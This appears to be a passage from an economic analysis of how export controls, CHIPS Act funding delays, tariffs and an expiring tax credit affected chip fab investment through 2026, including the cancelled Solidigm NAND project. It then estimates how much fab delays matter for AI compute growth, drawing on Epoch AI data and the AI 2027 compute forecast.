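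Doubts about AI demand clearly influenced TSMC until early 2026, and they haven't disappeared. Morningstar suspects that TSMC avoids giving a timetable for Arizona so that it can slow down if AI construction pauses. Such doubts are hard to separate from memories of past busts, because people partly judge a new boom by how earlier ones ended.

### How much of the caution comes from policy

The timing of the 2022 spending cuts suggests that policy played a small part. Micron announced its cut in capital spending about a week before the United States published broad controls on chip exports to China on 7 October, and cited weak demand. SK Hynix announced its cut almost three weeks after the controls, but Washington had already given its Chinese fabs a one-year exemption, and memory prices had been falling for months. China did not ban Micron's products from critical infrastructure until May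 2023. Companies may have anticipated some of these measures, but falling sales are enough to explain the cuts.

TSMC lowered its 2022 spending plan from about $40 billion to $36 billion six days after the export controls. It attributed about half of the cut to late machine deliveries and half to a weaker demand outlook, and said the controls would have a limited effect. In January 2026 Wei named tariffs as a risk, mainly for consumer products, and promised to be prudent, but TSMC still planned to spend at least a quarter more than the year before. When he repeated the warning in July, he mentioned component prices and the wider economy but not tariffs.

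Memory sales vary so much that ordinary policy risk adds little to the total uncertainty. From 2018 to 2024, their yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 38 per cent. If a new fab's value were equally volatile, adding an independent policy risk with a standard deviation of 10 per cent would raise the investment threshold by only about 4 per cent, assuming interest and payout rates of 4 per cent. This estimate does not cover a ban that makes a fab unusable, which would be a single large loss.

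Gulen and Ion's estimate for ordinary companies puts a rough upper limit on how much of the spending cuts policy uncertainty could explain. If policy uncertainty had doubled between 2022 and 2024, an average company would have invested 8.7 per cent less. That would account for about half of the 18 per cent fall in TSMC's capex over those years, and about a fifth of Micron's cut of over 40 per cent in 2023. The true shares are probably much smaller, because the cuts closely followed falling sales. Policy has had a clearer effect on where chipmakers invest. Morningstar describes the larger plan for Arizona as partly a hedge against tariffs.

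In late 2026, policy affected memory demand most clearly in China. Export controls and Beijing's import limits left Chinese cloud companies short of AI processors, so they needed fewer drives. According to 金融界's *TrendForce：DRAM仍供不应求 NAND最早明年Q1开始降价* (2026), the market in 2027 may depend partly on new rules for buying AI processors abroad and on how American policy towards data centres changes after the midterm elections. If NAND makers cut capex in 2027, the export controls and import limits will be part of the reason, more because they are strict than because they keep changing.

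## Case evidence: chip factories delayed, cancelled, moved or hastened

Falling NAND prices and an American export rule helped end a $45 billion chip project in December 2026. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, had planned to build two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York, but only if the US government let SK Hynix ship American tools to a fab in China. The export licences were still pending on 4 December, when two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the plan, according to The Korea Times' report *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

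A rough formula helps to judge how much such a decision matters for AI:

lost AI capacity = project's capacity × chance that policy stopped it × share that nobody else builds × share that AI chips were short of

If any of these factors is close to zero, so is the loss, however much the project would have cost.

### Solidigm and the empty clean room in Dalian

SK Hynix acquired its fab in Dalian, China, when it bought Intel's NAND business. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 but exempted the main foreign-owned fabs there, at first for a year and later indefinitely. SK Hynix built a new clean room in Dalian in 2023 and left it empty.

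In August 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew this licence-free status from the Chinese fabs of Samsung and SK Hynix, effective at the end of the year. TSMC's Nanjing fab soon lost it too. The department said it would license tools to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. It then approved shipments for 2026 only. In November 2026 SK Hynix was still negotiating a licence for the tools it needed to maintain its Dalian plant in 2027, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

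Yearly licences make planning harder even if officials renew every one. A machine can take more than a year to arrive and may then run for a decade, so a chipmaker has to order it without knowing whether it will be able to import the machine or its spare parts. For AI, the larger risk is at SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi, which makes a substantial part of the company's DRAM. Officials have given no sign that they plan to refuse maintenance tools there, but if they did, the memory shortage would get worse.

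The dispute over Dalian was about the meaning of "expand". SK Hynix argued that installing tools in a clean room it had already built would add no capacity. That is a generous reading, since the room could not make chips without tools. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, and one person told Reuters that the officials had seemed eager to find a solution. The company rewrote its applications with the department. But in late October Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler kept to the existing position, though he did not formally refuse the licence. The Treasury also had to waive its limits on investment in China, and it was waiting for Commerce to decide.

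The project also faced a deadline for a federal tax credit, which pays 35 per cent of the cost of a chip plant only if construction begins by the end of 2026. If all $45 billion had qualified, losing the credit would have raised the project's net cost by more than half, from about $29 billion to $45 billion. Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing, and it gave up its option to lease the land. China Money Network reports that Anthony Picente, the county executive, cited the missing licences and the expiring credit, and said Solidigm couldn't commit "to this site, or to any site, at this time".

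Money was short for other reasons too. SK Hynix had wanted to use profits from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for the New York project, and had considered listing Solidigm on an American stock exchange. It halted the listing in October, citing market conditions, after South Korean authorities raised concerns about its existing shareholders. NAND prices then fell in November, and one of Reuters' sources said the weaker market contributed to the decision.

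Solidigm probably would have at least begun building the fabs if it had received the licences in September, because prices were still rising and the credit was available. It is much less clear that it would have done so in December. A fab begun in 2027 would mostly sell its chips after 2029, so one year of surplus shouldn't have decided whether to build, but lower prices also reduced what Dalian could contribute. The licences were probably the main obstacle until October, and after that the market alone might have stopped the project.

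Most of the damage from policy here seems to have come from its strictness. Commerce's position against expansion hardly changed after August 2025. The uncertainty was about whether officials would make an exception, and their encouragement kept Solidigm hoping for one. A firm refusal in late August would have left Solidigm four months to look for other money before the credit expired.

The case also shows why frequent rule changes give companies a reason to invest early. If a company waits for the market to improve, the rules may no longer allow the investment. Under the old exemption, SK Hynix could have brought in tools until the end of 2025, but it had little reason to while NAND prices were low. Prices began to rise in late 2025, just as the exemption was ending.

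It is unclear whether the world has lost this capacity. Solidigm says it is considering sites around the world and has made no decision. A fab in another country would replace the lost output, probably some years later. The clean room in Dalian stays empty for now, but the Chinese chipmaker YMTC is expanding, and TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027.

The cancellation has almost no effect on AI chips. Data centres store data on NAND drives, but HBM and the most advanced processors have been much scarcer. NAND fabs don't use EUV machines, so the cancellation frees none for other chipmakers. SK Hynix, Solidigm's parent company, broke ground on 27 August on a plant in Indiana that will package HBM, according to *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans* (Wang, 2026). At about that time, Solidigm's executives began their meetings with Commerce, and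 the company was hesitating over an American plant for NAND, which would soon be plentiful.

### Why projects under the CHIPS Act slipped

In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip plants in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that by January 2025 the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements for 18 projects, but public records from June 2026 didn't show a final award for any of them.

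The review describes delays at seven of the 40 projects to illustrate the causes, but doesn't count how many fell behind in total. The seven projects belong to six companies that hold about 89 per cent of the awards and loans, so delay was common among the largest recipients.

| Project | Original date | Later date | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install tools |
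| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Doubts about the federal award; later, AI demand |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | none published | none published | Waiting for the Act to pass |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | third quarter of 2030 | Labour, supplies and environmental review |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand and too few customers |
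| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Larger project, market demand and residents' objections to the first site |

*Dates are for opening or the start of production. Some of the reasons come from local officials or the press.*

Doubts about federal money appear in three of the seven cases. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, but TSMC didn't have a final contract until November 2024. That wait of 27 months is almost as long as it takes to build a fab, and Samsung waited a month longer. The models of possible tax credits explain why a company might delay even a profitable project while it waits for such a decision.

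The same promise also led companies to start some work early. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that chipmakers had begun hiring in expectation of subsidies by June 2021, when the Senate had only just passed an earlier version of the bill. Hiring a few hundred engineers costs much less than ordering tools, so companies could prepare for the subsidy without committing to a fab.

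Labour shortages have less to do with changing rules, although a subsidy that encourages many companies to build at once makes skilled workers scarcer for all of them. TSMC couldn't find enough people in Arizona to install its equipment, and unions objected when it planned to bring workers from Taiwan. TSMC and the unions settled the dispute in December 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 67,000, or 58 per cent, of the American chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030 to stay unfilled.

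Environmental review delayed Micron, which wanted to fill more than 200 acres of wetland. Congress had exempted some subsidised chip plants from federal review in 2024, but the exemption did not cover this kind of work. Congress passed a wider permitting bill on 1 December 2026. ITI, a technology trade association, expects the law to make American development faster and more predictable (Janae Washington, 2026, *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness*). Speed should matter more than predictability, because in models of building time a long average delay does far more harm than uncertainty about its length.

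Micron's delay is among the most closely linked to AI, because its fab in Clay, New York, will make DRAM. But in June 2025 Micron announced a second fab in Idaho and said it would open before the Clay fab. Some of the delayed output therefore moved to a site where Micron could build sooner. Even without the delay, the Clay fab would have opened in 2028 at the earliest, when TrendForce and Samsung expect the memory shortage to be easing.

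Intel's delay looks worse in hindsight because TSMC's fabs were almost full in 2026, and a finished plant in Ohio might have attracted some of the customers TSMC couldn't serve. But those customers would first have had to redesign their chips for Intel's process. Intel had few orders when it postponed the opening, and steadier rules wouldn't have brought it customers.

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act and said he would renegotiate the awards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators in June that federal money should make up 4 per cent or less of a project's value. Only 2 of the 40 projects had awards of 5 per cent or less. Companies with signed contracts could no longer be sure of being paid on the agreed terms, even though no rule had changed.

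TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4 per cent of planned investment by promising to invest more. Samsung would have needed to raise its planned investment from $37 billion to almost $119 billion to get below that level, and it announced no change. The Congressional Research Service found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026. The threat to cancel or reduce awards therefore raised announced investment at two companies that already had strong reasons to expand, and had no visible effect on the others.

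Intel agreed to convert its award into a 9.9 per cent government shareholding in the company. In return, the government agreed to pay $5.7 billion promptly and released Intel from its construction milestones. Intel no longer doubted that it would get the money, but it had one fewer reason to finish on time.

### Samsung in Texas and TSMC in Arizona

Samsung and TSMC are useful to compare because they faced nearly the same American policies. They signed their preliminary agreements a week apart in April 2024 and their final contracts about five weeks apart at the end of that year. Both then faced Trump's threats to the CHIPS Act and the possibility of chip tariffs.

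Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was due to open in 2024. In May 2025 Mario Morales, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said the opening had slipped to 2028. Parvini (2025) reports in *Trump's tariffs could kill America's multibillion-dollar semiconductor manufacturing boom* that Morales suggested companies were delaying because they doubted they would get their funding or because of the new trade policy. But Samsung had announced its first delay in December 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, and it had a signed funding award by the time Morales spoke.

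A lack of customers fits the timing better. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, and Elon Musk said they would come from Taylor. Samsung then pressed ahead with equipping the fab. Trade policy was no more settled in July than in May, so the contract more likely explains the change of pace.

In January 2024 TSMC, which had customers throughout, postponed its second Arizona fab by at least a year and named uncertainty about its federal award as one reason. By December 2025 it was reportedly bringing the opening forward from 2028 to 2027, which an executive attributed to demand for AI. That same year, an analyst blamed policy for another company's delay in the same country and under the same government.

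Other differences between the two companies complicate the comparison. Samsung had trouble making its newest chips reliably and changed the technology it planned for Taylor. Uncertain rules may also have affected the companies differently because their order books differed. TSMC loses a great deal by opening a fab late, while Samsung lost little by waiting when it had nothing to make at Taylor. If that is typical, uncertainty mainly delays plants whose chips have few buyers yet, which limits its effect on AI.

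Taylor lost very little production before the Tesla contract, because a fab without orders wouldn't have produced much. The delay to TSMC's second Arizona fab is more likely to have caused a real loss. TSMC originally planned to open it in 2026, when the 3-nanometre chips it will make were scarce.

The slow federal award may have caused part of that delay. But TSMC was also cutting its worldwide spending when it announced the postponement, and it has since converted some 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work. A fair estimate of the loss due to policy is some fraction of one fab's output for about a year.

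American policy might also have reduced output somewhat by bringing the fab to Arizona. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say that fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. If moving a project to the United States adds a year to construction, the world loses a year of that fab's output, unless the company builds in both places or had no room for the fab in Taiwan.

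### A tariff that spares data centres

The United States has taxed some imported AI chips at 25 per cent since January 2026, but hardly any of the chips that American data centres use. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, explains that the tariff covers processors within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth but exempts seven uses, including research, repairs, consumer electronics and American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid no meaningful tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

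Data-centre owners can't be sure that the exemption will last. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep it, but had published nothing by late August. The exemption was still under review on 23 October, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, adds that the exemption covers only sites above 100 megawatts. It also warns of separate tariffs on countries that the government accuses of having excess manufacturing capacity.

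In September Lutnick told CNBC about the broader tariff he had in mind. "If you build here, you don't pay", he said, as The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports. Officials were also considering different rates and import quotas for each country, and a tariff on products that contain chips, such as laptops and servers.

CCIA estimates that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres, which implies that the taxed equipment makes up about 62 per cent of the cost. The group estimates that about $900 billion of planned American data-centre investment is at risk between 2027 and 2031. Its June estimate was half as large, and Stan explains that it included capacity that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere.

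Those outcomes affect the world's compute stock very differently. A data centre built in Canada instead of Texas still runs AI models. The estimate also concerns a tariff that is in force, so it doesn't measure how much investment the unfinished review has already put off. Imports in the first half of the year suggest that the review hasn't put off much.

A promise of tariff relief could lead chipmakers to hasten or delay investment. A company with no American plant has a reason to start one before the tariff arrives. But a company with an unannounced plan might hold it back until it knows which investments the government will count, so that it can offer the plan in exchange for relief. South Korea and the United States were discussing chip investments as part of wider negotiations in September, according to Wang, which gives Samsung and SK Hynix such a reason to wait.

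Lutnick's formula leaves details open, including whether a company earns relief by making a promise, starting construction or producing chips. Relief for promises would encourage large announcements with flexible timetables, and TSMC's expanded Arizona plan has some of these features. Relief for finished output would do more to hasten construction but would leave companies exposed to the tariff for years while they built.

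A broader tariff might also make American fabs more expensive. The January proclamation allows for tariffs on chipmaking machines. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab with $16 billion of tools, a 25 per cent tariff would add $2 billion to the cost if the owner imported half the tools. That would offset more than a quarter of the 35 per cent tax credit.

There is no well-documented case so far of a company cancelling an advanced fab because of the chip tariff. The tariff has most clearly affected where companies promise to build, as in the simulation by Zhuo and Tiew, where only a tariff made an American site worthwhile.

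### A tax credit with a deadline

Companies can plan around a tax credit more easily than around a grant because the credit is a fixed percentage of qualifying costs. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, points out that chipmakers couldn't be sure what grant or loan they would get from the CHIPS programme or how long the negotiations would take.

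The semiconductor tax credit's weakness is its deadline. In 2025 Congress raised the rate from 25 to 35 per cent for plants and equipment that enter use after that year, but it kept the deadline for starting construction at 31 December 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* (2025) states the main objection in its title. The owner of a $20 billion fab already under construction gained up to $2 billion for a decision it had made before the change. A company just starting to look for a site had about 18 months to begin building.

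A company that could meet the deadline has a very strong incentive to hurry, because the credit for a $20 billion fab is worth up to $7 billion. Under Treasury rules, construction counts as begun once the company starts significant physical work or has spent at least 5 per cent of the cost, in this case $1 billion. Spending that sum a year early costs about $100 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent. If the company intends to build anyway, hurrying pays as long as it sees more than about a 1.4 per cent chance that the credit will lapse for good. The company must then keep the project moving after it starts.

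Congress had not extended the credit by early December 2026. Leddy, in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, reports that in August the most senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's tax committee called for an extension. The House version of one bill would extend the credit to 2031. Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, opposes an extension, arguing that letting the credit expire is the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres.

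The old Congress also had little time left. Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in November, and *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the party struggled to get its own members to turn up for votes. The permitting bill passed less than two weeks later, so a bipartisan measure still had some chance of passing. The next Congress could also revive the credit after it lapses, as earlier Congresses did for wind farms.

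The industry presents the deadline as a cause of delay. Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill* quotes a SEMI executive as saying the deadline is "creating real uncertainty for companies planning projects today". SEMI (2026) adds that the deadline doesn't allow for the years a company needs to find a site, get permits and arrange finance. Both statements come from a group that was lobbying for an extension. The deadline can stop a company that isn't ready, as it may have done to Solidigm, but the lost money hurts that company much more than the uncertainty does.

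SEMI's forecast shows no sign that many companies are rushing to meet the deadline. If they were, construction starts in the United States should bunch up in 2026 and drop in 2027. 이 (2026), in *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*, reports that SEMI expects companies to start 3 new fabs or production lines in the United States in 2026 and 4 in 2027. Worldwide, it expects 20 in 2026 and 18 in 2027. These figures cover plants for 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips.

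The numbers are so small that one or two projects that companies brought forward could easily go unnoticed. A company might also qualify by spending 5 per cent of a project's cost in 2026 but not be recorded as starting construction until a year later. Still, a rush like the one among wind developers in 2012 seems unlikely, because a chipmaker without a site a year before the deadline can do little to meet it.

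### American growth within a growing world total

SEMI forecasts that spending on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs in the United States will rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029. World spending would grow from about $149 billion to $227 billion over the same period. The American share would therefore increase from 12 to 18 per cent.

If the United States kept its 2026 share, it would spend about $28 billion in 2029. The remaining $13 billion or so, almost 6 per cent of the world total, is a rough upper limit on how much equipment spending moves there from other countries by that year. Spending in the rest of the world would still grow by more than 40 per cent, so most of the American increase doesn't have to come at other countries' expense.

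Equipment spending is a better guide to capacity here than total investment, because buildings and labour cost more in the United States, while most tools cost about the same everywhere. But the SEMI total combines spending on tools for very different products, including NAND, car chips and HBM.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that unstable policy deters chipmakers. The United States has changed its chip rules more often than most countries since 2022, yet its equipment spending is forecast to grow by 31 per cent a year, twice as fast as the world's. Steadier rules might have produced even faster growth, or the same growth with smaller subsidies. The forecast could also prove wrong. SEMI made it less than two months before Solidigm gave up on New York, and the trade association's members say that American investment depends on keeping the tax credit.

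### Projects that nobody announced

Lists of delayed and cancelled fabs omit many of the projects that policy is most likely to stop, because a company that privately considers a plant, studies the licence rules and gives up has no reason to announce it. But outsiders learned of Solidigm's plan before the company had committed to a site, because it spent months negotiating with local officials and two federal departments.

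Such lists can also exaggerate losses. Politicians reward large announcements, and a company seeking tariff relief may announce fabs that it will build only if everything goes well. If it later drops one, that looks like a loss even if the company was never likely to build it.

The reasons companies give need similar care. TSMC cited uncertainty about its federal award in January 2024, three months before it reached a preliminary agreement with the government. Samsung was reportedly pressing officials to pay out faster at about the time it announced its delay. Both stood to gain from the idea that slow funding was holding up American fabs. Intel's explanation, that it lacked customers, is easier to believe because it had nothing to gain by admitting this.

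Officials have their own reasons to assign blame. A spokesperson for New York's governor, a Democrat, said it was unfortunate that the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for Solidigm. The company's public statement didn't mention licences.

Companies leave some evidence of their plans before announcing them. The study of hiring found that chipmakers were preparing for subsidies more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. Job advertisements could also reveal abandoned plans, as could land options, permit applications and early orders for tools. The most useful comparison would be between projects that needed an export licence and similar ones that didn't, but the US government generally keeps licence applications confidential.

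## Compute data and forecasts: how much a delay in chip capacity matters

How much a delayed or cancelled fab matters for AI depends on how fast the world is adding computing power and which component is scarcest at the time the fab was due to open. Total computing power has grown so quickly that even a large shortfall in chips may set it back by only a few weeks.

### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database that estimates how many AI chips each designer has sold, using company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed relative to an Nvidia H100. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 units and the weaker H20 as 0.15.

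Epoch AI fitted a steady trend to quarterly sales and found that they had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, however, it estimated that quarterly sales had grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both figures can be true because only the longer trend includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

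The 3.3 figure is the growth rate of compute sales, although people often quote it as the growth rate of the compute stock. The stock is roughly the sum of all past sales, because few chips have worn out compared with the number of new ones.

| Year | Sold that year | Times previous year | Total sold since 2022 | Times previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
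| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 2.5 | about 20 | about 2.9 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents, added up from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The last row uses its rounded total for the end of 2025.*

When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because it was built up from the much smaller sales of earlier years. If sales grow 2.5 times again in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times its size a year before. The rate of 3.3 therefore describes the recent past better than the near future. Part of the jump in 2024 comes from missing data, because the database has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before that year. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 3.1 times.

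Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July, and buyers may have been waiting for them. Shipments of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show no slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that they doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, about 2.5 times as many as a year earlier.

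H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. When Epoch AI also included memory and the links between chips, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A shortage of memory could therefore do more harm than the usual measure would show.

### The scarcest component

Advanced packaging capacity limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC then expanded it quickly. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

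High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest component during 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The four leading American chip designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for two thirds of their component spending.

Advanced logic (the processor itself) was easier to get than HBM or packaging. In 2025 the four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12 per cent of the wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Makers of phones and PCs used most of the rest, so AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding them. These shares depend on estimated prices and yields, but errors in those estimates can't explain so wide a gap.

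Spare capacity for making logic chips is shrinking. Nvidia's Rubin chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whose production lines were close to full in 2026, and Epoch AI expects logic-chip capacity to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

An AI chip needs all three components, so the scarcest one sets the limit:

chips made = the smallest of (logic, HBM, packaging)

where each term is the number of chips that the supply of that component would allow. Suppose there is enough logic for 130 chips, HBM for 100 and packaging for 115. (These numbers are invented.) If a late logic fab cuts the first number to 117, the world still gets 100 AI chips. If a late memory fab cuts the second to 90, it gets ten fewer, and some logic and packaging capacity goes unused.

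The bottleneck moved from packaging to memory within about a year, much less time than it takes to build a fab. People deciding on a fab in late 2026, and officials whose rules might delay it, therefore can't know which component will be scarcest when it opens or whether a delay would do much harm.

### AI 2027's forecast and what happened

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much computing power would be available for this. He multiplied two growth rates:

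1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.2 times a year

The efficiency figure extends a historical trend in how much computing a given area of chip can do. Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production. He thought the capacity for each would double every year, but reduced this by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
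| Added in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 | about 53, if sales grow 2.5 times a year |
| Stock at end of 2027 | 100 | about 135, on the same assumption |

*Millions of H100-equivalents.*

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10 per cent too low, a gap equal to only about five weeks of growth. Packaging capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 that year, close to the doubling he assumed before his deduction, so the deduction may have been too large. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, his forecast for the end of 2026 will be about a quarter too low.

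He was also roughly right about how many advanced wafers AI would need. He put AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production at no more than 3 per cent in 2023, and by 2025 it was about 12 per cent, doubling each year. But he thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, which looks doubtful now that TSMC's leading fabs are nearly full.

Dean expected limits on wafer production to slow annual growth in chip output from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25, starting in 2028. With efficiency still improving, total compute sold would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The forecast therefore includes a sharp slowdown unrelated to policy, which begins just when fab delays caused by today's rules would matter most.

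In Dean's forecast, policy mainly affects who gets the chips. He assumed that export controls would remain poorly enforced, so the share of the world's AI chips owned by China's four largest internet companies falls only from 9 to 8 per cent. His production figures do not account for tariffs, licences or subsidies.

### When larger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of AI compute would slow for a different reason. Investors don't know how much money a much larger AI system will earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to invest in stages and see what the products from each stage earn before deciding on the next. Waiting has option value here too, but because of uncertainty about AI revenue rather than rules.

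Each stage also takes longer than the one before, because larger amounts of compute require larger things to be built first.

| What a lab has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
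| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this table, Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

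The lead time grows by less than two years between $15 billion and a trillion, but the extra time accumulates over successive rounds of growth into a delay of five years. To reach a trillion dollars, OpenAI needs a little over five rounds of 2.2-fold growth, and each round lengthens the lead time by about four months. If a round used to take 12 months, the next five take 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 months, which is five years longer in total than five rounds of 12 months. This is a reconstruction of the estimate, but it shows how strongly the result depends on investors waiting for each round to finish.

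Edelman and Ho acknowledged that they could be wrong in several ways. Better tests of AI models might show investors, before a system's release, how much it will earn. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. They thought lead times might rise by as little as four months for each tenfold increase, which would shorten the five-year delay to less than two years. Bottlenecks they had missed, such as a lack of trained workers, could make it longer. They also expected labs to keep raising the compute used in single training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, by giving training a larger share of their total compute.

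So far the slowdown hasn't reached the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. These figures are still a weak test of the argument, because neither lab is large enough to need a new fab of its own.

A lab that spends $300 billion doesn't have to commit the money before TSMC breaks ground on a fab, because TSMC builds for all its customers together and makes its own forecast of their demand. Combined orders should let fabs start earlier than Edelman and Ho's table implies.

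In the model, a rule that slows fab construction lengthens only the rounds that need more fab capacity. A licence that takes six months to obtain would add a year in total for a lab that had to wait for a new fab in each of two rounds, but would make little difference to a lab buying chips from existing lines.

### How long leading labs can outgrow the world

A shortfall in world supply doesn't have to slow the most advanced AI developers, because they use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

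| Developer | Compute used | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents.*

Together they used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation. Smaller AI companies and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media used much of the rest.

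In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than world supply only until they hold most of it. Their share changes according to

future share = present share × (labs' growth ÷ world growth)^years

Josh You supposed that the two labs start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 per cent within five. After that, their growth would have to slow to the world's pace, unless world supply grew faster. Quadrupling the world's compute every year would mean more than doubling AI investment annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thought this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

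If world supply grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the labs reach 80 per cent of world compute in about three years. A policy that slows chip production would therefore make them reach the limit sooner, but they might not notice at first. With a 20 per cent share, they could make up for a 7 per cent shortfall in world supply by raising their share to 21.5 per cent. With an 80 per cent share, they would need to raise it to 86 per cent, with few other users left to outbid.

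A fab that a company postpones in late 2026 would otherwise have begun producing useful quantities of chips between late 2028 and the end of 2031. On these simple assumptions, the two labs would be running out of room to grow at around the same time. This estimate could easily be wrong because it assumes that their fastest growth continues for several more years.

The labs must also persuade chip owners to rent to them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Meta have their own models to run.

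### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that a tenth of the world's AI chip supply always arrives a year late, while the compute stock grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. (This and the next few examples are illustrations, not forecasts.) A year ago the stock was 30 per cent of its present size, so the late tenth contributes 3 per cent instead of 10, and the stock is about 7 per cent smaller than it would be without the delay. At that growth rate, it makes up the difference in about 22 days.

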